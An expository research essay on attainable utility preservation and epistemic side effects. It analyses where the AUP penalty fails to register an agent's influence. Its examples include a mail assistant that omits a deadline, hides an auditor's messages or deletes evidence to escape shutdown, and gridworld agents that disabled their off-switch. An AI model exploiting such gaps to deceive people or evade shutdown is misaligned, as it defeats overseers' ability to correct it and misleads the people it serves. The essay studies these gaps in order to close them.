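# Kinds of influence that an agent's observation features leave out

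## How the penalty works and what it reads

An impact measure puts a number on how much an AI agent's action changes the world. Designers subtract that number from the agent's reward, which penalizes large changes even when nobody thought to forbid them. They need this penalty because they can easily say what a machine should do but cannot list everything it should leave alone. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) treats this as a version of the "frame problem", an old puzzle in AI about the many effects of any one action. Its examples range from a robot that breaks equipment to a content recommender that radicalizes its users. The robot's camera can show the broken equipment, but the recommender receives data on its users' clicks, not their politics.

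Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact measure that Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed with colleagues from 2018 on. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue goals it was not asked to pursue, called auxiliary rewards. Designers have usually computed these rewards from the agent's observations. This raises the question of how much the penalty can reflect changes to things the agent does not observe, such as what people believe or who gets told what, and whether auxiliary rewards built on something richer would reflect more of them.

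### A robot in a hallway

A cleaning robot works in a flat and has a camera at ankle height. The *state* of the flat is everything that affects what happens next, such as where the chairs are, whether the vase in the hall is whole, and whether somebody left the kitchen tap running. At each step the robot receives an *observation*, which here is the camera image. The image does not show the tap, so it leaves part of the state undetermined. This is called *partial observability*. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to each step, such as 1 whenever the hall floor is clean.

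The robot tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later reward counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a default of γ = 0.996 in its small test worlds, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about two thirds of its value. The 2020 experiments use γ = 0.97, so the same reward keeps about a twentieth.

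The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s,a), is the discounted total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for that reward. The *attainable utility* of a reward is the highest such total the robot can expect from its current state. It measures future prospects, so it is more like what a person could earn in the coming year than what is in their bank account.

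### The formula

In the form of 2020, the agent trains on the following reward instead of the plain one:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

R is the primary reward for the task, Q_i gives the Q-values for the i-th of N auxiliary rewards, and ∅ is the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing. For each auxiliary reward, the formula takes the absolute difference between the Q-value of the action and the Q-value of doing nothing for one step. It then averages these differences, multiplies the average by λ and subtracts the result from R.

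Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a reward of 1 on every step from now on is worth 10. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step in which the camera shows an upright vase, and another gives 1 for each step in which the image is dark, as it is under the sofa. If the robot waits, it could have the vase in view in three steps (worth 7.29) or be under the sofa in five (5.90). If it drives straight through the vase, the vase value drops to 0 and the sofa value rises to 6.56, because the sofa is now a step closer. These changes of 7.29 and 0.66 average just under 4, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.4. Driving around the vase brings both views a step closer, and the penalty is about 0.07. Neither auxiliary reward is related to cleaning or includes the information that people dislike broken vases.

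Each part of the formula solves a design problem. The no-op, for example, gives the penalty a new baseline at every step, which avoids the problems of two alternatives. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted would give it an incentive to undo its own work. In a 2019 example from Turner and colleagues, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal could collect the reward and then throw the vase away, returning the world to how it would have been.

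The penalty uses an absolute value so that it also discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people would switch the agent off if it did nothing, after which it could achieve no auxiliary goal. Hiding from them would *raise* every auxiliary Q-value relative to doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. In one of the 2019 test worlds, a version that penalized only losses disabled its off-switch, while the full version, which looked several steps ahead, left the switch alone.

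One can read λ, the weight on the penalty, as the designers' degree of doubt about the primary reward. If λ is too high, the agent stops acting. The 2019 version also divided the penalty by the sum of the no-op Q-values, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so all the auxiliary Q-values fell to zero and the penalty before division equalled the divisor. The net reward for finishing the task was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

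The formula also gives only a small penalty for changes the agent can undo, such as pushing aside a crate that it can put back later. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the attainable utilities of those states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any reward with values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97 and k = 1, that bound is 1, while the largest possible attainable utility is about 33.

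### From whole histories to a single number

Turner's first formulation, in 2018, used the agent's history, the alternating record of its actions and observations, instead of states. An auxiliary goal was any computable function that grades a history between 0 and 1. The penalty summed over all such functions, with more weight on those that a short program can express. The agent estimated what it could attain under each function using its own model of which observation would probably follow which action. No machine can compute a sum over every computable function, so the formulation was a statement of the principle that goals concern what the agent will do and see.

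The 2019 experiments replaced the infinite set with a small number of random rewards. The test worlds were gridworlds, boards of a few squares on which the agent might wedge a crate into a corner or bump into a human on the way to its goal. Turner's *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), an informal account of the results, puts the off-switch level at about 19 states. For each auxiliary reward, the researchers gave every state of the board a random number between 0 and 1. They used 30 such rewards by default and found that five were enough. The agent could see the whole board, and about the only thing it could not observe was the number of steps elapsed. A reward on states and a reward on observations are therefore practically the same in these gridworlds, so the results provide almost no evidence about what happens when the two differ.

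Assigning each state a random number as its auxiliary reward doesn't work in larger worlds, because an agent would need far too much experience to learn the Q-values. The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. Its levels have billions of states, so the experiments used an auxiliary reward learned from pictures of the game instead.

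The pipeline begins with an *encoder*. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, by default spread over eight levels, and the program stores what appears on the screen. It shrinks each frame and turns the colors into brightness values. An autoencoder then trains on the frames. This is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild the input on the other side, and here the middle layer held exactly one number. After training, the researchers kept the first half of the network, the encoder. Its output for a frame, that one number, *is* the auxiliary reward. (An earlier version had squeezed each frame into 16 numbers and combined them with random weights.)

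An agent then trains for a million steps with the encoder's number as its only reward. This produces the auxiliary Q-network, which estimates, for any situation and action, how much of that reward the agent could accumulate from there.

In the last stage, the researchers froze the Q-network and used the penalty to train a new agent on the actual game for 3.9 million steps. At every step, the Q-network estimated the value of the chosen action and of the no-op, and the program subtracted λ times the gap between the two estimates from the game reward. λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty had much effect.

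The penalty worked surprisingly well, reducing side effects on all four tasks by between a quarter and nearly three quarters. However, the auxiliary rewards came from shrunken, colorless screens, while the agent learned the task from the game's internal representation, so the penalty was based on less information about the world than the agent had. Nobody knew what the encoder's one number represented. When Turner announced the paper in a forum post of the same title (2020), a reader objected that the encoder would probably drop small details that matter a great deal, such as the death of one person in a crowded world. Turner answered that he did not understand the encoder well enough to predict whether it would.

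### The case for observations

Numbers computed from an agent's observations, by hand or by a learned encoder, are *observation features*. Why build a safety measure on them when people care about the world itself?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) bases its penalty on the agent's observations partly because a goal about the world needs an ontology, an inventory of the kinds of things there are. To penalize damage to vases, designers must find the concept of a vase in the agent, in a form they can identify, and hope that it survives further learning. A goal defined over a camera feed needs no such inventory. An older alternative, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It requires a sensible way to represent those states, and a naive version has to estimate reachability between every pair of them, whereas AUP needs one Q-function per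 auxiliary reward.

An impact penalty is meant to limit harm when designers have given the agent the wrong goals. If the penalty depends on a learned model of human values, the same mistake can corrupt both the goals and the penalty. Random functions of observations avoid this problem because they contain no judgment about what is good.

According to the explanation given in 2019, preserving an agent's ability to achieve nonsense goals also protects things people want because attainable utilities rise and fall together. Wrecking an expensive machine makes it harder to achieve every goal that could have used the machine, including the correct goal that the designers failed to write down. If attainable utilities were unrelated across goals, we would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". Five were enough in the gridworlds and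 one was enough in SafeLife, which is decent evidence for the correlation in those worlds.

But the argument covers only things that the agent could have used and that affect what it could later observe. The 2019 paper only speculated that, in partially observable worlds, "a small sample of somewhat task-relevant auxiliary reward functions" would keep the agent careful. The 2020 paper listed such worlds among the things it had not tried, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the speculation without testing it. Later variants have changed the inputs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) computes auxiliary utilities from the agent's beliefs about a hidden state, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accept any numerical score in place of a Q-value.

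### An assistant with no body

In June 2021, Turner added a note to his account of the results saying that he expected AUP to have trouble in "non-embodied domains", where the agent does not physically handle nearby objects. Much office work fits that description.

Suppose a software assistant handles a manager's mail. It reads and files messages, writes summaries, sends replies and accepts or declines meetings. It observes the inbox, the folders and the calendar, but not what the manager thinks or what people say in the corridor. Its primary reward is for an empty inbox by six o'clock. Its no-op leaves everything as it is for one step. Its auxiliary rewards are random functions of features of the mailbox, such as the number of unread messages or an encoder's output for the screen.

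Such an assistant can have at least four kinds of influence that its features may leave out:

- It can change beliefs, as when its summary of a supplier's complaint omits the deadline and the manager concludes that there is no hurry.
- It can control an information channel, for instance with a filter that sends the auditor's messages to a folder nobody opens.
- It can gain leverage over people and institutions, if colleagues get used to sending their approvals through it and a word from it is enough to speed up or stall a purchase.
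- And it can have effects that are out of view or late: a meeting it declines loses a contract for a branch office abroad, or a renewal it accepts today binds the company next year.

The inbox may well be empty at six in all of these cases. That is not enough to avoid the AUP penalty, because the penalty depends on what the assistant could bring about in the mailbox afterwards, and a manager with a false belief may write different mail tomorrow.

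## When an effect the agent does not see can still change the penalty

An effect can reach the AUP penalty directly, indirectly or not at all. If the mail assistant deletes forty messages, the message count changes immediately, and so does any auxiliary reward computed from it (*direct registration*). If the assistant misleads the manager, who then sends different mail next week, today's features stay the same but the range of attainable features changes, and attainable utilities may change with it (*indirect registration*). If the misled manager only votes differently in a meeting that leaves no trace in the mailbox, the effect does not register.

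AUP is more interesting than a penalty on changed pixels because it can register effects indirectly, so in principle it covers things that no feature represents. This indirect registration has an exact limit, which follows from the formula in a few steps.

### The zero-penalty result

Write h for everything the agent has done and observed so far, and φ_t for the features t steps from now. A *policy* π is a rule that picks each later action from what the agent has observed by then. The Q-value of action a for auxiliary reward R_i is

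$$Q_i(h,a) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(\varphi_t)\;\middle|\; h,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

Now suppose that the future features have the same probabilities after a as after the no-op, whichever policy the agent follows next:

$$P(\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\ldots \mid h,a,\pi) = P(\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\ldots \mid h,\varnothing,\pi)\quad\text{for every } \pi$$

Then the penalty is zero:

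1. Fix one policy and one auxiliary reward. The expected discounted total depends only on the probabilities of the feature sequences. These are the same in both cases, so the totals are equal.
2. The totals are equal for every policy, so the best total over all policies is equal too. Hence Q_i(h,a) = Q_i(h,∅).
3. Every term in the penalty is therefore the difference between two equal numbers. The average of N zeros is zero, and λ times zero is zero.

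Drawing more auxiliary rewards only adds zeros to the penalty, and raising λ doesn't change it. Overman and Bayati calibrate λ while the system runs instead of fixing it, which gives them formal guarantees on the rate of violations, but no value of λ can turn a zero difference into a penalty. They also allow any score in place of a Q-value, which avoids the result only if the score depends on something besides the features.

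In practice, nearly every action leaves some trace, even if it is only a message in the "sent" folder, so the result is more useful for comparing two actions. If an honest summary and a misleading one lead to the same feature probabilities under every later policy, they receive the same penalty, and the penalty gives the assistant no reason to prefer the honest one.

An effect doesn't have to be completely hidden from the features to leave the Q-values nearly unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the action changes the probability of any event in the future features by at most ε, whichever policy follows, then each Q-value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the change is at most 0.2, while Q-values can range from 0 to 20.

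However, "for every policy" is a demanding condition. The assistant must have no way to find out what the manager believes, even if it never would in practice. If it could ask the manager when the supplier's deadline is, and its summary would change the answer, then at least one policy leads to different features and the proof no longer applies. People usually say what they believe when asked, so many changed beliefs fail the condition. A secret ballot, or a grudge that the manager would deny, comes closer to meeting it.

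### Why a visible difference may still cost nothing

The converse of the result does not always hold. An action can change which features are attainable without incurring a penalty, because AUP compares only the best achievable totals, and only for the goals the designers sampled.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a formal study of which options serve many goals at once, defines two useful terms. A policy's *visit distribution* is the discounted time the agent will spend in each state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of that time multiplied by the state's reward. A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if it is strictly the best one for at least one reward function. The same reasoning works with features in place of states. Losing a non-dominated option lowers attainable utility only for the reward functions that favored it, while losing a dominated option never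 lowers it.

Turner gave an example on the research podcast AXRP (2021) that shows how rarely an unseen effect may change the penalty. You can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and could take a moment to upgrade your teleporter to reach that place too. For most goals the upgrade is worthless, because you want to be somewhere else. If there are 1,000 places and each auxiliary reward scores them at random, opening up the last place raises attainable utility for one reward in a thousand. The chance that the penalty reflects the change at all is then about 3% with 30 random rewards, and 0.1% with a single reward, as in SafeLife.

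*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post by Turner that introduced AUP, proves that any action that changes the agent's ability to pursue its own goal must also change its ability to pursue at least one other goal. But the proof relies on the infinite set of all computable goals, so it doesn't guarantee that a designer's sample of, say, thirty will include an affected one.

Learned Q-values can also differ from exact ones. A frozen network like the one in SafeLife can reflect a manager's reactions only if similar reactions followed similar actions often enough during training, and its training included no data on a manager who joined last week. Even in SafeLife, where there were no people to predict, Turner and colleagues found that auxiliary rewards built from a wider encoder output were harder to learn. In most settings side effects increased with the width, presumably because the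 Q-network had learned those rewards badly. Estimation errors can also produce a penalty where the true difference is zero, but these errors are unrelated to the hidden effect. In the 2018 design the agent uses its own predictive model, so a reaction it fails to foresee adds nothing to the penalty.

### Three versions of a misleading summary

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no attainable utility exceeds 20. A supplier has complained and set a deadline. The assistant can give the manager a summary that omits the deadline. If it does nothing, the manager reads the full complaint.

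Suppose first that the company misses the deadline and pays a late fee, which the manager takes out of the training fund. The new budget arrives in the mailbox 20 steps later. One auxiliary reward function gives 1 if the budget shows the fund intact. After the no-op, the attainable utility for this reward is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. After the summary it is 0, provided the assistant cannot repair the damage. So the belief changes the attainable utility by about 0.36, although no feature represents beliefs. If the budget stayed on the screen permanently and the reward were given at every step, the change would be about 7.2.

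Indirect registration is working as intended here, but the penalty can be very small. If only one of 30 auxiliary rewards depends on the budget, averaging reduces the 0.36 to 0.012. With λ at 0.1, the assistant loses 0.0012, while an empty inbox earns it a reward of 1.

The penalty also depends on whether the action hurts or helps an auxiliary goal. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 if the budget shows the fund *cut*. The misleading summary serves this goal, but after a no-op the assistant could send the same summary one step later and get the same cut, so the attainable utility barely changes. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates the same weakness with an off-switch and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At γ = 0.95, disabling the switch now is worth 20, while waiting a step and then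 disabling it is worth 19. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is 20. A one-step comparison penalizes an action for what it destroys, but barely penalizes it for gains the agent could also have made a step later.

In a version of the story with no late fee, the belief changes only the manager's vote on a committee that keeps no minutes, and nothing the assistant could do would ever reveal that vote. The zero-penalty result then applies, so the belief adds nothing to the penalty. This is true even if the vote decides whether a branch office closes, because the calculation does not take the size of this effect into account.

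In a final version of the late fee example, the assistant can send a one-line correction at the next step. An intact training fund is now about as attainable after the summary as after the no-op, so the difference is near zero. The general bound for changes that an agent can undo in one step is 1 out of 20, and the difference here is smaller. But attainable utility measures what the assistant *could* do, and nothing makes it send the correction. Meanwhile, the manager tells the supplier to wait, and colleagues plan their week around a wrong date.

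The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing always incurs zero penalty. The assistant can therefore let the chance of a correction lapse without being penalized, either then or later, when a correction would come too late to help. The penalty even discourages the correction, because at the last moment when it would still save the fund, sending it changes an attainable utility relative to silence and so incurs a penalty.

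Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on side effects, and colleagues had already described this problem using the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase, but closing the door counts as an impact. When the host of AXRP raised the example, Turner said he did not yet know how to keep the benefits of the step-by-step comparison without this problem.

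Looking further ahead is a partial remedy. In a *rollout*, the agent simulates its action followed by several no-ops, and compares the outcome with that of the same number of no-ops alone. In this simulation, the misleading summary followed by silence leads to a cut fund, so the assistant is penalized as soon as it sends the summary. This requires a model good enough to predict what the manager will do. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the simulated agent can never follow through on a plan. An assistant that sends a rough summary, intending to complete it a minute later, is therefore penalized as if it never would.

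### Do people's reactions close the gap?

Turner's 2018 post gives the best argument that indirect registration is enough, calling the idea *approval incentives*. People can notice effects that the assistant's features leave out. If they discover that it has misled the manager, they may switch it off. Shutdown puts every auxiliary goal out of reach, so anything that makes it more likely lowers all the attainable utilities at once. An effect that the agent never observes would thus change the penalty through other people's responses. Turner speculated that the agent would be "dramatically less likely to take actions we might disapprove of".

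Suppose each auxiliary goal is worth about 10 at any time, and the misleading summary adds a 10% chance that the manager finds out and switches the assistant off at step 20. Each goal then loses 0.36 × 10 × 0.1, or about 0.36. The training-fund goal lost as much in the budget example, but here *every* goal loses it, so, encouragingly, averaging doesn't shrink the loss.

Approval would also make the penalty depend on whether a change is good or bad, not just on its size. An accurate summary that leads the manager to enlarge the training fund may change attainable utilities as much as a misleading one that leads to a cut. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste, so the controller may choose a process with a little toxic waste over one with a lot of harmless waste. Adjusting λ does not help, because the plant stands idle if λ is high and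 may run the toxic process if λ is low. Human disapproval could distinguish the toxic process from the harmless one, but the penalty would then depend on human judgment, including its mistakes, which AUP was meant to avoid.

How much of this holds depends on several premises, most obviously that people find out. Turner conceded that the agent might still do small bad things if it was "practically sure we won't find out". The word "small" gives little reassurance, because the ordinary penalty on changes in attainable utility was supposed to keep such harms small.

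That ordinary penalty is zero for an effect that leaves no trace in the features. If people don't find out about the effect, nothing in AUP limits the size of the harm. Approval incentives therefore cover effects that people notice and the agent does not, such as an angry conversation in the corridor, but not effects that both miss. Changed beliefs are often among the effects that both miss, since a person who holds a false belief does not know it is false. The 2018 post lists concealment among the ways to game the penalty.

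Another premise is that shutdown follows from bad behavior and little else. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, the agent is penalized as much for making shutdown *less* likely as for making it more likely. Turner proposed that people commit in advance to leaving the agent on until its run ends, it reports that a failsafe has activated, or they see it misbehave. The chance of an early shutdown then starts near zero and can only rise. Few offices treat their software this way, so an assistant that the company might replace next month would be penalized for unusually good work, because that work makes its replacement less likely.

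The argument also fails if the agent can escape the consequences. Attainable utility is the value of the best possible policy for each auxiliary goal, and that policy may include avoiding the shutdown. If the assistant could delete the evidence at the next step, the risk of discovery would hardly lower its attainable utility. In the 2019 off-switch test, the version of AUP with learned Q-values and a one-step comparison disabled the switch at every λ low enough for it to finish a task. The full version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. The SafeLife experiments returned to the one-step comparison.

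The off-switch test did not involve disapproval either, because the shutdown came on a fixed schedule, whatever else the agent did. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) later presented a theory in which a human corrects the agent partway through, but the time of the correction does not depend on the agent's behavior, and both the human and the agent see the full state of the world. The argument about approval incentives therefore still has no experimental support.

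Turner also argued for indirect registration on the grounds that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent can't pursue any goal if it is dead, and it can pursue most goals better if it is faster. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* turned this intuition into theorems. Roughly, they show that when an agent must choose between branches, the one with more options is optimal for most reward functions. If so, a hidden effect that makes the agent more powerful should change the attainable utility of nearly any auxiliary reward, however arbitrary.

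The evidence from gridworlds is mixed. Turner and colleagues let agents act for ten steps, then scored them on how well they could pursue a goal revealed only at that point. In a world with a crate that the agent could wedge into a corner, AUP beat an ordinary agent on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world with a person whom the agent could bump into, AUP did better on only 493, about half, and the researchers were unsure why. AUP avoided the side effect in both worlds, but in the second, not bumping into the person seems to have made little difference to the agent's power.

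"Power" also has a narrow meaning here. It is an average of attainable utilities, so when the goals concern a mailbox, it means power over the mailbox. Influence on a committee counts if the assistant could use it to get more storage, wider permissions or different mail. It often could, and the case for AUP is fairly good for that kind of influence. The case is much weaker when an effect on people brings the agent nothing. Turner said on AXRP that he did not think AUP really helps against manipulation, except where manipulation is a means of gaining power. For example, an assistant that leaves out a deadline so that it can clear its inbox sooner misleads the manager but gains no power.

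## Changes in what other agents believe

If a summary leaves out a deadline, the manager who reads it comes away with a false belief, even though nothing was broken or deleted. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) give a general account of such harms in *Epistemic Side Effects*. An *epistemic effect* is a change that an agent's actions cause in what someone knows or believes. It is an *epistemic side effect* if it was not explicitly part of the agent's objective. The same researchers had proposed the term a year earlier in a workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, because research on side effects had dealt almost entirely with physical ones.

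They distinguish three types:

- **False beliefs.** Someone eats the chocolate cake in your fridge while you are out, and you still expect to have it after dinner. An agent can also create false beliefs by saying something untrue, or by doing something that onlookers misread.
- **Ignorance.** Someone changes your password, and you no longer know how to get into your account.
- **Harmful true beliefs.** Bob thinks the mall is closed. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him that it is open, so he goes and gets infected.

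In the cake example, you believe the same thing you believed this morning, but the belief is now false because the contents of the fridge have changed. Klassen and colleagues count only true beliefs as knowledge, so you have lost knowledge. Even a perfect readout of your beliefs wouldn't reveal that loss unless something compared the readout with the contents of the fridge.

Ordinary reward functions make no such comparison. In reinforcement learning, a reward normally depends on the state of the environment, which designers describe as a list of objects and their locations. Your brain is also part of the state, since it affects what happens next, but designers don't write rewards over neurons. If an agent eats the cake, the plate ends up empty whether or not you see it happen, so the agent earns the same reward. An AUP penalty computed from pictures of the kitchen can differ between the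 two cases only if your later behavior would show up in those pictures.

In a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones. People can see and respond to a broken vase, but they can't inspect someone else's beliefs, so changes in those beliefs are harder to predict and detect.

### Valuing a state through another person's eyes

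Klassen and colleagues propose a method that rewards a robot for leaving a human in a good position. The method takes into account what the human has and hasn't seen, but it does not represent beliefs explicitly.

The robot acts first and then leaves. The human then pursues a goal that the robot doesn't know for certain. When the robot finishes, it receives a bonus proportional to the total reward the human can expect to collect from then on. This extends an earlier method by the same researchers for humans who see everything. For such a human, the bonus depends only on the state s and can be written as V(s), the expected return from s.

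For a human who sees only part of the kitchen, V(s) has no definite value. Suppose the plates are in the left-hand cupboard and two people each want one. Anna watched the robot put them there, so she walks straight to them. Ben didn't, and he opens the right-hand cupboard first. Ben needs more steps from the same state, so the state alone doesn't determine the return.

The method therefore uses a *history-state value function*, V(h,s), where h is everything the human has observed so far. The history determines what the human will do, and the state determines how the kitchen will respond. The robot's reward is

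$$r' = \begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if the robot has not finished}\\[4pt] \alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\left[V(h,s_{t+1})\right] & \text{if it has}\end{cases}$$

Here r is the robot's reward for its own task, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the robot's task and the human's prospects. The human's value function depends on what they want and how they pursue it. The robot is uncertain about this function, so P assigns a probability to each one the human might have. A false belief lowers V(h,s) whenever the history leads the human to a cupboard that the robot has emptied.

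This bonus depends on what another person will achieve with their actual policy, including its mistakes, whereas AUP uses the agent's own best policy. The difference is essential because the best conceivable policy for Ben would, by luck, take him straight to the left-hand cupboard, and his false belief would not hinder him.

The designers still need a way to obtain P. The workshop paper suggests drawing many possible goals for the human, training a simulated human on each with only the human's restricted view, and averaging the resulting values. This requires the robot to know what the human can observe and to have roughly the same actions available as the human.

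The bonus also rewards the robot for improving the human's position. If designers only want the robot to avoid harm, they can cap the bonus at the value of the starting state, so that the robot gets no extra reward for leaving the human better off. The capped bonus still depends only on the human's overall position, so a robot could create a false belief that adds three steps to the human's task and make up for it by moving something else three steps closer.

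### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a small gridworld with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, then the human comes in to get something. The human can't see into closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point.

In experiments A to C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and can put them away anywhere. The human will want one or the other, and the robot considers both equally likely. In D, the floor is wet, which the human can tell only from a sign in the middle of the room, and the robot knocks the sign over if it takes its shortest path. In E, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food, doesn't notice that it has expired, eats it and gets sick.

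The researchers compared three robots. One had only its own task reward. Another received the bonus but assumed that the human sees everything. The last used V(h,s). The table gives the extra cost to the human in each case:

| Experiment | Task reward only | Assumes human sees everything | Uses V(h,s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: human needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
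| C: as A, but human checks only one cupboard | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor and sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The robot with only its task reward put everything in the corner cupboard, because that was quickest. In A, the human then lost 7 points looking for the dishes, and in C, where the human gave up after one cupboard, they never finished (hence −∞). The robot that assumed the human sees everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, which is a shorter walk for someone who knows where to go. The robot with V(h,s) put each thing back where the human expected it, giving up 4 points of its own to do so. With α₂ at 4.01 this was clearly worthwhile, because if everything were in the corner cupboard, the human would lose 7 points with probability one half, which would lower the robot's expected reward by about 14.

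In the wet-floor example, the robot's concern for the human's return did not help without a model of what the human can see. The robot assumed that the human sees everything, including the water, so it treated the sign as useless and drove straight over it.

The experiments did not include AUP, but its behavior is fairly easy to predict. The robot leaves before the human enters, so it never observes the consequences of a false belief, and AUP cannot register the belief indirectly. An AUP robot might still drive around the sign, because a fallen sign it couldn't pick up would change which views of the kitchen it could bring about. That would protect the sign only as an object, like a vase. Moving the dishes to another cupboard is easy to undo, so the penalty would be small, and it would be the same whether or not the human was watching.

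These results do little more than demonstrate the idea. The robot saw the whole kitchen and knew exactly what the human could see. The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand, and every action had a deterministic outcome. Experiment C is mildly encouraging, because the robot did no harm even though its assumptions about the human were wrong. But putting things back where people expect them is a good policy under almost any model of the human, and most epistemic side effects have no such simple remedy.

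The method also penalizes a false belief only if it reduces the human's return. If the assistant deceives the manager about something the manager never acts on, V(h,s) is unchanged, although many people would say the deception is bad in itself. It is also hard to express goals of finding something out, such as learning where an object is.

Experiment E also has a worrying side, because the robot protects the human by closing the cupboard to hide a fact. The workshop paper mentions that a news app might censor bad news to avoid upsetting its readers. If the app's model predicts that readers will do better without the news, the formula rewards the censorship for the same reason that it rewards closing the cupboard.

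### Do beliefs show in behavior?

A defender of AUP could argue that a separate model of beliefs is unnecessary, because beliefs matter mostly when people act on them, and attainable utilities can already reflect those actions, as with the cut in the training fund. This is correct for beliefs that people act on soon and in view of the agent.

One difficulty is that people often act on a changed belief only much later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.6% of its value. A higher discount factor would help, but then the agent has to predict what a person will do months from now because of something they read today. If the agent waits to observe the behavior instead, the belief will already have affected what the person does.

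Very different beliefs can also produce the same behavior. A manager who tells the supplier to wait may not know about the deadline, or may know about it and think the supplier is bluffing. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes an extreme case from a maze experiment. An observer who can see only three cells of the maze guesses the agent's next move at every step, and the agent earns reward when the guess is right. The agent went to a hidden cell and kept choosing "down" forever. The observer correctly guessed "down" every time while believing that the agent was somewhere else, so the guesses gave no sign that the belief was wrong. Adding a small penalty for each move fixed this.

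Some evidence also comes from real people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. They also changed attitudes, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

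With so few conditions, the true correlations could be considerably higher, so these two numbers are weak evidence on their own, but a more detailed finding supports them. Telling the model to rely on information roughly tripled the change in support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but signatures rose by about the same amount either way, 12 points with that instruction and 13 without. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An agent that could observe only signatures would have learned very little about whose attitudes it had changed.

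### Putting beliefs into the model

The alternative is to represent beliefs explicitly. Some methods called "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others, don't do this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a side-effect penalty based on random rewards, much like AUP, with a bonus that the agent computes by evaluating other people's situations as if they were its own. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent with the penalty alone never rescued a person trapped in a water vat, while an agent with both terms smashed the vat and rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes. But being trapped in a vat is a matter of location, and the bonus doesn't depend on what the person believes.

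*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) describes a planner that does model beliefs. The planner takes a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The description includes statements such as "Alice believes that the key is in the drawer", which the planner treats like any other fact that actions can make true or false. Designers can also add weighted *epistemic preferences*, which are beliefs they would like agents to have but don't insist on. The planner then looks for a plan that reaches the goal and maximizes the total weight of the preferences it satisfies.

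The paper defines four types of preference. *Truth* means that an agent correctly believes a given fact, and *misconception* means that the agent wrongly believes it. *Conscious* means that the agent believes it, true or not, and *oblivious* means that the agent at least considers it possible. For safety, designers could automatically generate a truth preference for every agent and every fact, without having to anticipate each dangerous misunderstanding.

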